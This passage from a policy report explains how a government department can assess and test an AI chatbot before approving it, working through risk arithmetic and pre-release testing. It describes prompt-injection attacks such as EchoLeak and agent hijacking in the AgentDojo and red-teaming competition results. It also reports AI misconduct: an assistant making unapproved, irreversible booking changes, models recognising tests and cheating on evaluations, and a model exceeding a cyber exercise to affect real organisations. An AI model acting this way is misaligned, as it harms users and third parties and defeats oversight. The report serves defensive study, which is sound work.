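Ireland is richer and its guidelines are more modest, but it has a similar problem. Half of the survey's twelve respondents lacked access to people with the right skills, while only one cited budget or resources. This suggests that money alone wouldn't quickly solve the shortage, although the sample is small. The guidelines contain more than 70 questions, many with several parts. If each took an hour to answer with evidence, assessing one AI system would take one person about two working weeks. NCSC-IE tells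 bodies to apply the questions in proportion to the risk, but deciding which ones matter takes some of the expertise that small bodies lack.

Shared minimum standards have to come before specialist capacity, because agencies won't wait for specialists before using AI. The survey suggests that Irish officials are already using unapproved AI tools, and most respondents planned new pilots within a year. If the government withheld guidance until every public body had a specialist, those pilots would go ahead without it. Agencies can also use the standards to decide what kind of specialist to hire and what to put in their contracts. Respondents asked NCSC-IE for a checklist of "must have" controls and a list of approved tools.

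This argument is convincing for a short minimum standard that ordinary IT staff can carry out, and the evidence on Cyber Essentials also supports it. It is much less convincing for a policy like Pakistan's, where the main safeguards depend on institutions that don't exist yet. The critics note that the policy has no risk tiers. Tiers would help a government with few auditors choose which systems to audit. Some of the policy's measures could start at once. A public register of government AI systems needs a few clerks and an instruction to every ministry, but Pakistan would have to train people before it could audit those systems' decisions.

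## Assessing a public AI project before approval, 2024 to 2026

National frameworks leave the hardest judgement to the body that runs the system. At the Department of Benefits, the authorising official has a threat model listing eight things that could go wrong with the chatbot. She can't approve or refuse the project from that list alone, because it doesn't estimate how often each might happen or how much harm it would do. A risk assessment adds those estimates and proposes a response to each threat. All the department's figures below are invented.

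### From scope to signature

The department first writes down the system's purpose and limits. NCSC-IE asks public bodies to document the use, name its owner, and state which data the system will use and which it must not. The chatbot's scope includes read access to the claims register. It excludes next year's plan to let claimants change their bank accounts, so signing this assessment won't approve that plan.

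The project team then lists the assets and names an owner for each. NCSC-IE's list includes some that the team might forget, such as the access that a vendor's support staff have. The data owners should help the team, because they may be the only ones who know that some addresses in the register belong to people in hiding.

The team takes the threats from the threat model but has to rewrite them as specific events, because nobody can estimate how often "prompt injection" will happen. The team can discuss an event such as "Hidden instructions in an uploaded letter cause the chatbot to disclose a claimant's details".

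The team estimates the likelihood of each event from its own logs, incidents at similar services and published research. Often this evidence shows that an attack is possible but not how common it will be. In 2025, for example, researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to NCSC-IE, an attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it sent private information from earlier chats to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. This is good evidence that the letter attack could work against a real product, but it doesn't help the team much in estimating how often anyone will try it on a benefits office.

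When assessing impact, the team should keep the department's costs separate from the harm to claimants. The department pays for investigators, compensation and extra helpline staff, but the harm to claimants never appears in its accounts.

The team then looks at existing controls, and should count only those that somebody has checked. It helps to estimate each likelihood twice, with and without the controls. If disclosures would go from rare to daily without the look-up tool's identity check, the department knows that check is essential.

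Treatment means choosing what to do about the risk. The department can reduce it with another control, avoid it by dropping a feature, accept it, or pass some of the cost to an insurer or supplier. Insurance covers the department's bills but doesn't restore the privacy of someone whose address has leaked.

The risk that remains after controls are applied is the residual risk. The official who gives the authorisation to operate needs this stated in plain words, such as "we expect one disclosure every eight years, typically affecting 300 people". NCSC-IE wants formal approval before development begins as well as before release. This is sensible because it is much harder to refuse a chatbot after the department has paid for it.

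The assessment expires when the system changes. NCSC-IE asks for retesting after major patches, model updates, new data and edits to the standing instructions. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its Tessa chatbot because it had begun giving harmful dieting advice after a move to a generative AI system. NCSC-IE attributes this to too little testing and risk assessment after the update. The Department of Benefits might also reassess its chatbot after adding a tool, permission or group of users, after the supplier takes on a new subcontractor, or after an incident at a similar service. The department also needs a fixed review date, because threats can change while the chatbot stays the same.

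### What a supplier can prove

Much of the evidence has to come from the supplier. If the model is closed, meaning the supplier runs it and keeps its weights private, some questions will remain unanswered however helpful the supplier is.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What the buyer of a closed model still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| What software does the service contain? | A software bill of materials (a list of components and versions) and a record of how quickly the supplier patches | Whether the list is complete |
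| Does the company manage security well? | An ISO 27001 certificate, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether controls worked over a period | Whether the model resists manipulation, which these audits don't normally cover |
| What happens to claimants' questions? | Contract terms on storage, location and training, and a list of subcontractors | Whether the supplier keeps to the terms day to day |
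| What did the model learn from? | A summary of data sources and a certificate that they contain nothing known to be compromised | The training data itself |
| How does the model behave under attack? | Test methods, results and known weaknesses | The weights, and any results the supplier kept back |
| Will the model change? | A fixed version and a promise of notice | Whether the supplier has altered filters or instructions around the model |

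NCSC-IE asks for most of the evidence in the first three rows, and tells buyers to examine the company that supplies the underlying model as well as the vendor. It also asks whether somebody has reviewed the documents, which is a useful check because a department can easily collect a long audit report and file it unread.

An open model, whose weights anyone can download, solves part of the problem because the department can freeze the version and run it on its own machines. But the department often can't see an open model's training data either, and nobody can find a backdoor just by reading billions of weights. With either kind of model, the department can test behaviour from outside and limit what the model can reach.

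If a supplier won't answer a question, the team should widen the range of its likelihood estimate, because leaving it unchanged treats silence as reassurance.

### Likelihood times impact

Most organisations combine the two estimates in a matrix. Each threat gets a rank from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and the team multiplies them. The department uses these scales:

| Rank | Likelihood | Impact |
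|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 10 years | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10 times a year | €1 million to €10 million |
| 5 | More than 10 times a year | Over €10 million |

The team thinks the chatbot will disclose claim details to the wrong person about 0.3 times a year, or roughly once every three years, and that each disclosure will cost €2 million. The risk therefore scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which multiply to 12 out of a possible 25.

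Matrices are popular for good reasons. A team can score eight threats in an afternoon, people from different professions can join in, and the obviously trivial threats drop out. The arithmetic is poor, though, even when the scales have numbers attached, as these do. (Many have only words like "possible", which two assessors can read quite differently.)

Very different risks can get the same score. An event that happens 0.11 times a year and costs €1.1 million scores 12, and so does one that happens 0.9 times a year and costs €9 million. The average yearly loss is €121,000 for the first and €8.1 million for the second.

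The scores can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. An event with a frequency of 0.9 a year and a cost of €900,000 scores 9, but its average yearly loss is €810,000, nearly seven times the €121,000 average yearly loss of the event that scored 12.

Multiplying ranks also pushes rare disasters down the list. Suppose a minor fault costs €300,000 and happens 0.3 times a year, while a data centre fire costs €30 million and happens 0.003 times a year. Both average €90,000 a year, but the fault scores 9 and the fire scores 5, even though most governments would, if anything, worry more about the fire.

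Finally, a matrix can hide the benefit of a control. If the department cuts disclosures from 0.3 to 0.12 a year, the likelihood rank stays at 3 and the score at 12, so an official looking only at the score would conclude that the control had no effect.

### Expected annual loss

The usual alternative is to drop the ranks and multiply the estimates themselves:

expected annual loss = incidents per year × average cost of an incident

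For disclosures through the chatbot, this is 0.3 × €2 million = €0.6 million a year.

The department can now return to whether it should block claim look-ups in any conversation with an attachment, a question it left open in its threat model. The team expects this rule to make 25,000 claimants a year phone the helpline instead, which would cost €150,000 a year at €6 a call. It also thinks 60% of disclosures would start with an uploaded letter, and that the rule would stop all of those.

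Disclosures would then fall from 0.3 to 0.12 a year, and the expected annual loss from €600,000 to €240,000. The rule would save €360,000 a year and cost €150,000, a net gain of €210,000.

The team should check how much this result depends on the figure of 0.3 disclosures a year. The rule saves €1.2 million (60% of €2 million) for every disclosure that would otherwise have happened. It therefore breaks even at 0.125 disclosures a year (€150,000 ÷ €1.2 million), or one every eight years.

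| Incidents a year without the rule | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | €60,000 | −€90,000 |
| 0.125 | €150,000 | €0 |
| 0.3 | €360,000 | €210,000 |
| 1 | €1.2 million | €1.05 million |

The other two estimates have some room for error. At 0.3 incidents a year, the rule would still pay for itself if it stopped only a quarter of them, or if each one cost €850,000. The frequency estimate is the least certain because a new chatbot has no record of incidents.

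Waiting a year to see whether disclosures occur would give the department only weak evidence of their rate. If disclosures happen independently at a steady rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of a year without any is 74%. At 0.125 a year, it is 88%. The department should therefore expect a quiet first year in either case. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the rate is below 0.125 a year, it would need about 24 chatbot-years without a disclosure, for example from 24 similar chatbots over one year. No single department has that many, which is a good reason for departments to pool their incident records.

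Expected loss hides the severity of rare disasters. A leak that costs €60 million and happens once a century has the same expected loss as the department's €2 million disclosures, but a small department might never recover from it. The €2 million also excludes the harm to a woman whose violent former partner finds out where she lives. For harm like that, the department shouldn't decide by comparing sums of money. It can keep the addresses of people in hiding out of the look-up tool's reach, regardless of the expected loss.

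### The Irish chatbot as a model assessment

NCSC-IE's guidelines include a fictional scenario that comes close to a complete assessment of a public chatbot. In it, a large department has a public assistant, an internal version for caseworkers and an open-source model on a private cloud. The service handles several hundred thousand enquiries a year.

The assistant's scope is unusually clear. It informs people and points them to the right process, but it never determines eligibility or anything else that affects their rights, and the department builds that limit into the design. When the steering group chooses a model, it also records what would make it switch to another. This is good practice because such conditions are easier to set before people grow attached to a product.

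The team's threat model covers floods of traffic, attempts to persuade the model to break its rules, and prompt injection. It also covers the possibility of a member of the public extracting internal guidance through the public version, a threat the Department of Benefits doesn't face. The team lists the model's weights and the pipeline that brings documents into the index as sensitive assets.

Several of the controls are better than those in the Department of Benefits' plan. When a document enters the index, software removes content that could act as hidden instructions and checks the document against its source. Only authorised owners can add documents, and somebody reviews each addition. The public assistant cites its sources, refuses questions outside its scope, and filters its answers for personal data.

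The team releases the system in stages, and the steering group approves each one. A group of caseworkers tries the internal version before the public gets access. Named staff can suspend the system, and the team tests a separate kill switch for each version. After release, the team tests new versions of the model away from the live service, and has a plan for moving to another model if a critical flaw goes unpatched.

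All this takes a dedicated engineering team and a specialist contractor. The department runs the model itself, so it has to track security flaws in the model, the software that runs it and everything they depend on. If the department rented a model, the supplier would do much of that work.

The scenario is a good guide to what an assessment should cover and in what order. It is less useful for deciding how much security is enough, because it gives no likelihoods, impacts or costs. Readers can't tell why the department chose these controls over others, or which it would drop if money ran short. The steering group signs a residual risk assessment when the system retires, but the scenario doesn't describe the risk the group accepted at launch. NCSC-IE's national risk assessment has no scores either, and leaves each body to assess its own risks.

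### What American agencies left out

US agencies had already faced the same problem on a larger scale. An executive order of October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors, such as energy and water, plus elections. In December 2024 GAO published a review that checked each assessment for six activities.

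| Activity | Assessments that fully did it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 |

The agencies described their uses of AI and proposed remedies, but only one assessment gave any likelihoods, and none had a measure that combined likelihood with harm. GAO found that without such a measure, the agencies couldn't properly match remedies to risks. The remedies were sensible, but the agencies had no basis for deciding which to pay for first.

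The agencies blamed the deadline, among other things. GAO put much of the responsibility on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose guidance hadn't asked for everything an assessment needs. DHS also didn't issue its template until December 2023, which left agencies at most two months to use it. One strength of the accompanying guidance was that, besides attacks using AI and attacks on AI, it had a category for failures of design and implementation, which can happen without an attacker.

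In August 2024 DHS issued a new template that still didn't fully cover likelihood. It planned another update for that November and accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the remaining gaps. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open. DHS said a wider review of infrastructure policy had paused the work, and estimated it would finish on 31 March 2027.

GAO checked that the assessments contained the right elements but didn't check their accuracy. An agency could have passed by rating the likelihood of every risk as medium, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily have meant a better assessment.

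### How the threat estimates moved in 2026

A department that does want to estimate likelihood needs some idea of what attackers are doing, and official views on that have changed quickly. In January 2024, Britain's NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, but unevenly, with the more sophisticated uses limited to well-equipped attackers. Its November 2026 annual review went further. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028.

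On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. That forecast covers the whole country, so a department can't simply copy it into its own assessment. An 85% chance of at least one such attack in two years works out at an average of about 0.95 attacks a year. If there were 1,000 equally exposed operators, each would face about one chance in a thousand a year. The real figure could be much higher, because "at least one" could turn out to be 50.

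The same review, *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), has firmer evidence on how attackers get in. NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote access services. The Department of Benefits should probably address the security of its council passwords before less common threats.

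The US GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, similarly describes AI as magnifying traditional attacks. In one of its examples, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used stolen credentials and several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no two-step sign-in. GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so a department has no standard measure to use in its estimates.

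The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials cite this rise as evidence that AI is already transforming cyber security.

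Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, though, so a department shouldn't raise its estimates in proportion to the number of known flaws. It has more reason to check how quickly it and its suppliers install fixes, because NCSC's review found that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that already have a fix.

Officials disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September an NCSC technology chief argued that attackers can, for now, use AI more freely than defenders. Six weeks later the agency's annual review described a "structural advantage" for defenders, who control their own systems, but warned that they would have to invest to realise it. On 1 December NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* stated that progress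 in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their cyber risk.

A reassessment is more likely to change a decision that was close. Suppose the Department of Benefits had estimated 0.08 disclosures a year and rejected the rule on attachments because it would have saved only €96,000. If the department now thinks attacks are twice as likely, the saving rises to €192,000 and the rule is worth having. At 0.3 disclosures a year, the rule was already worth having, so doubling the estimate does not change the decision.

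### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics can fairly object that such figures give false precision. Nobody measured the 0.3, but once it has become "€600,000 a year" in a table, an official may treat it like a figure from the accounts. The estimate is also easy to manipulate. A project manager who dislikes the rule on attachments can lower it to 0.1, so that the rule no longer pays for itself, and nobody can prove the manager wrong.

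But an assessor who writes "medium" is also guessing, and gives a reviewer less to question. If the manager writes 0.1, a reviewer can ask why it isn't 0.3 and what evidence would change the answer. The break-even point makes the estimate easier, because the official only has to judge whether disclosures are likely to happen more than once in eight years, not whether the true rate is 0.2 or 0.5 a year. Officials who leave likelihood out still have to guess when they decide what to pay for, as the American assessments showed, but they don't record their reasons.

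On balance, the estimates seem worth making if the team gives ranges and records the source of each. An entry for the chatbot might read "between 0.05 and 1 disclosure a year, best guess 0.3, based on the judgement of four staff". The expected loss would then be between €100,000 and €2 million a year. That range includes the break-even point, so the rule on attachments is probably worth its cost but might not be.

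Because the range is so wide, the department may do better to collect data than to argue about the estimate. It could adopt the rule for six months, scan the letters that claimants upload, and count how many contain hidden instructions. Attempts are probably far more common than successful disclosures, so counting them could narrow the range much faster than waiting for a disclosure.

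## Testing before release, and what agents changed, 2025 to 2026

The Department of Benefits estimated that its chatbot would disclose claim details between 0.05 and 1 times a year, a wide range for an official signing off on the risk. Testing can narrow the range by measuring how often an attack works, though it can't show in advance how many people will attack the chatbot.

### What a pre-release test consists of

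The team first writes down what counts as passing, as the Irish guidelines recommend. A usable criterion specifies the attack, the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. One example is "In 2,400 trials with letters that contain hidden instructions, no claim details reach anyone but the claimant."

The next step is red teaming, in which authorised people or programs attack the system and look for anything that works. They should attack the assembled service, including its tools, standing instructions and permissions.

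When a red team's attack succeeds once, the team knows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The team therefore repeats each attack many times, since a model can refuse 20 times and comply on the 21st.

After each update, the team tests again and restarts the count of clean trials from zero. It should rerun every attack that has ever worked, along with some new ones that the supplier has not had a chance to train against.

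### Why a few clean runs prove little

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

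| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Successes this would allow in 1,000 real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Fewer than 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 20 clean trials can't distinguish a safe chatbot from one that fails one time in ten.

The department can also use the rule to work out how many trials it needs. Suppose it expects 100 malicious letters a year and will tolerate one successful attack in eight years. That is one success in 800 letters, so it needs about 2,400 clean trials, which is where the figure in the criterion above came from. If there are failures, the bound is higher. Three failures in 1,000 trials, a result that assessors had to judge for themselves under the British Code, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

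### Attackers who adapt

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real attacks. If the team runs the same letter 2,400 times, it learns little about the next one, which an attacker will have written to get past the defences.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment that tested how easily attackers could hijack an AI agent. CAISI is the centre within NIST that tests AI models. Its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent doing an ordinary task comes across planted text telling it to do something harmful. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

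Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for. The model is more than two years old, so both figures are out of date, but the gap between them is still a good reason to distrust any test that uses only published attacks.

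CAISI also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. If every attempt at each task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so attempts at some tasks must have nearly always failed. CAISI recommends reporting results by task because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

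*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, much larger test, a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

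A success rate of 0.5% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants don't seem to have run out of ideas.

These rates are better for comparing models than for forecasting attacks. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and real attackers seldom know that much. But participants had only one turn, so they couldn't adjust an attack mid-conversation. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

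CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A department that tests a robust model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore overestimate its security.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the study. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers plan to keep testing the latest models against new scenarios.

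### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Programmers can stop SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms, by sending commands and user input to the database separately. Many assume someone will find a similar fix for prompt injection.

David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that this assumption is dangerous. A database handles instructions and data separately, so programmers can enforce the difference, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to its standing instructions or by marking outside text as data, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. Blocking known phrases is a particularly poor defence, because an attacker can reword an instruction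 in endless ways.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Designers should therefore assume that the impact of a successful injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If they can't tolerate the risk that remains after other safeguards, they may need to do the job without a language model. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

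His argument is based on how current models work, and he writes only that the problem may never go away. The competition results are consistent with his argument, but they would also be consistent with developers slowly solving the problem. A department approving a system this winter can assume for planning that the problem will remain, without deciding whether it can be solved.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases but few of their owners had put defences in place. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as organisations add generative AI to most of their software.

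### What agents add

A prompt injection can do only as much harm as the system's tools allow. A hidden instruction that would make a simple chatbot give a false answer could make an agent with access to the payments system move money.

Such an attack is harder to notice because the agent uses credentials that the organisation trusts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an invented example. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. A criminal compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, while the audit logs look normal.

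Some agents keep notes from one session and read them in the next, so a planted instruction can remain in the notes after staff delete the document it came from. Cleaning up after an attack therefore means checking the agent's notes as well as the documents.

An agent with tools can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. In August, ASD (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. ASD's alert on such behaviour, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, gives advice on mitigation. A red team that tests only with hostile letters would miss a case like this, so the department should also give its agent awkward but honest requests and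 check what it does to fulfil them.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

Most of the joint guidance applies established security measures to software that chooses its own actions. The right-hand column shows how the Department of Benefits might apply the guidance.

| Measure | What ASD and its partners recommend | In the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Minimum access, checked at every request, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions | A credential that opens one claimant's record and expires when she signs out replaces the account that can read any claim |
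| Separate identities | Each agent has its own keys, and services refuse any agent missing from a trusted register | The chatbot and the letter-sorting tool never share a login |
| Human approval | Designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent | An official approves each change of bank account |
| Logging | Records cover tool use, retrieved information and changes of permission, and the agent can't write to them | The register records the claimant, the agent and the approving official |
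| Reversal | Operators can return to a version known to behave well, and can undo the agent's actions | The department keeps the old account number and holds the first payment to a new one for three days |

The first row covers the common mistake of checking permissions only when a program starts. The program may then keep using an approval that should have expired hours ago.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the official relies on the agent's own summary. Participants in the competition repeatedly got agents to do something harmful and then give the user an innocent-looking answer. Ordinary software should therefore produce the approval screen by reading the pending change directly, and should show the old account number, the new one and the text that led to the request.

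Scale is also a problem for logs. According to the joint guidance, agents produce long, repetitive records that are hard to extract anything useful from. David C suggests looking for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. This may let the department catch an attack before it succeeds.

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A claims register is sensitive, so on a strict reading the chatbot's look-up tool already goes beyond the advice, and the plan to let the chatbot change bank accounts goes well beyond it. The advice isn't binding, and the department could argue that the checks around the model reduce the risk enough, but the authorising official should know that she would be departing from the advice.

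She might also ask why this task needs an agent. The agencies recommend considering other ways to handle repetitive work, and the department's old web form already lets claimants change their account numbers. The chatbot could link to that form.

ASD (2026) reports that mid-tier models running in a good harness, ASD's term for the scaffolding around one or more models, can match the best models at finding security flaws. A supplier's test of the model therefore covers only part of what determines an agent's behaviour. The department should retest whenever its contractor changes the harness, even if the model stays the same. ASD has published separate guidance on how harnesses affect security, governance and operational risk.

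### Models that recognise a test

Every test described so far relies on a model behaving the same way in testing as in service, which is now doubtful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation examines whether a model acts as its developers intend, including when it has a chance to do otherwise.

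If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more trials won't correct it. Ten thousand trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.03% on the model's failure rate under test conditions, but that bound doesn't apply to its failure rate in service.

It isn't clear how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, since a model can consider that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audit looked in the models' internal activity for signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) by cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size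 or direction. The objection is fair, because readers need both to correct the test results.

In another study, UK AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real deployment data. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers now need access to more than a model's answers. A department renting a closed model is unlikely to get that access.

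Models can also inflate their test results, because a model that exploits a loophole can appear to have a skill it lacks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read what the agent did as well as count how often it completed the task.

The department can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic letters and plausible invented claimants instead of "Test User 001". It can also run a new version on copies of live questions, without showing anyone the answers, and compare its behaviour with how it behaved in testing. But the best protection is to put the important guarantees in ordinary software. A look-up tool that checks whether a record belongs to the claimant works the same way in a test as in service.

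Testing an agent can also harm outsiders. In a security exercise, UK AISI told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the developer's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

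UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, starting to monitor runs in real time and reassessing how it designs evaluations. A benefits department's tests are much less risky, but it should still run them on an isolated copy of the system, with invented claims and no working connection to the real register.

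### AI-led searches and machine-checked proofs

Some evidence concerns the ordinary software around a model, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves under test. AI has made two kinds of this evidence much easier to obtain.

According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), British officials used advanced AI models in a series of internal hackathons to look for weaknesses in public-sector systems. They found more than 400 flaws, which the government then patched. The AI minister said the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The faster repairs may matter more than the number of flaws found, since attackers can still exploit a known flaw until staff fix it.

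The number of flaws found doesn't show how many are left. A department can make a rough estimate by commissioning two separate searches. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's flaws (20 of 40), so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 60. Together the searches found 50 different flaws, which leaves about ten. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two AI tools probably miss the same difficult flaws, so the number left is likely to be higher.

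ASD points out that attackers can use the same tools, and that defenders benefit only if they have enough people to check the results and fix the flaws. A department that can fix five flaws a week gains little at first from a report listing 400, unless the report puts the most dangerous ones at the top.

The other kind of evidence is formal proof. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input within its stated limits, and a small program checks each step. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work; the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification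 feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

Each proof guarantees only the property it states. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain kind of chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

For the Department of Benefits, the obvious candidate is the look-up tool. A programmer could try to prove that it returns only records that belong to the signed-in claimant. A proof would be much stronger evidence than 1,000 refused requests, and the department would no longer need the 3/*n* rule for that property. The proof would still depend on the identity service naming the right person, the register listing the right owner, and the department running the same code it proved correct.

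Nobody can yet do the same for the chatbot's answers, because "never follows a malicious instruction in a letter" has no precise meaning. The difference between an instruction and an innocent sentence depends on what the text means, whereas a program can apply "never reveals a stranger's record" by comparing identities.

### What government access to models adds

Governments have also begun to examine the most advanced models before release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is still a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls in June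 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models until July.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

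UK AISI has resumed testing advanced models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. A country that relies on such tests can therefore lose them if another government blocks access. UK AISI has no plans to impose rules on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it describes its role as contributing expertise to shared technical standards.

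This access is useful to an agency that buys AI. Government testers can get models before the public does, employ specialists whom few departments could hire, and compare suppliers under the same conditions. If the testers publish their results or share them with departments, buyers could avoid a model found to be unusually easy to manipulate. In early November the US administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

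Even a full report on the model would leave out most of what the Department of Benefits has to approve. Government testers don't examine the department's standing instructions, its contractor's harness, the council pages in its index or the powers of its look-up tool. They may also have tested a different version from the one the supplier provides six months later. An auditor who confirms that the supplier has a competent safety team hasn't checked whether the chatbot will show a claimant her neighbour's payments. The authorising official can ask her supplier for any government test results on the exact version she is buying, but her own team must still run the 2,400 letters.

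## Incident response, and the Medicare portal breach, 2025 to December 2026

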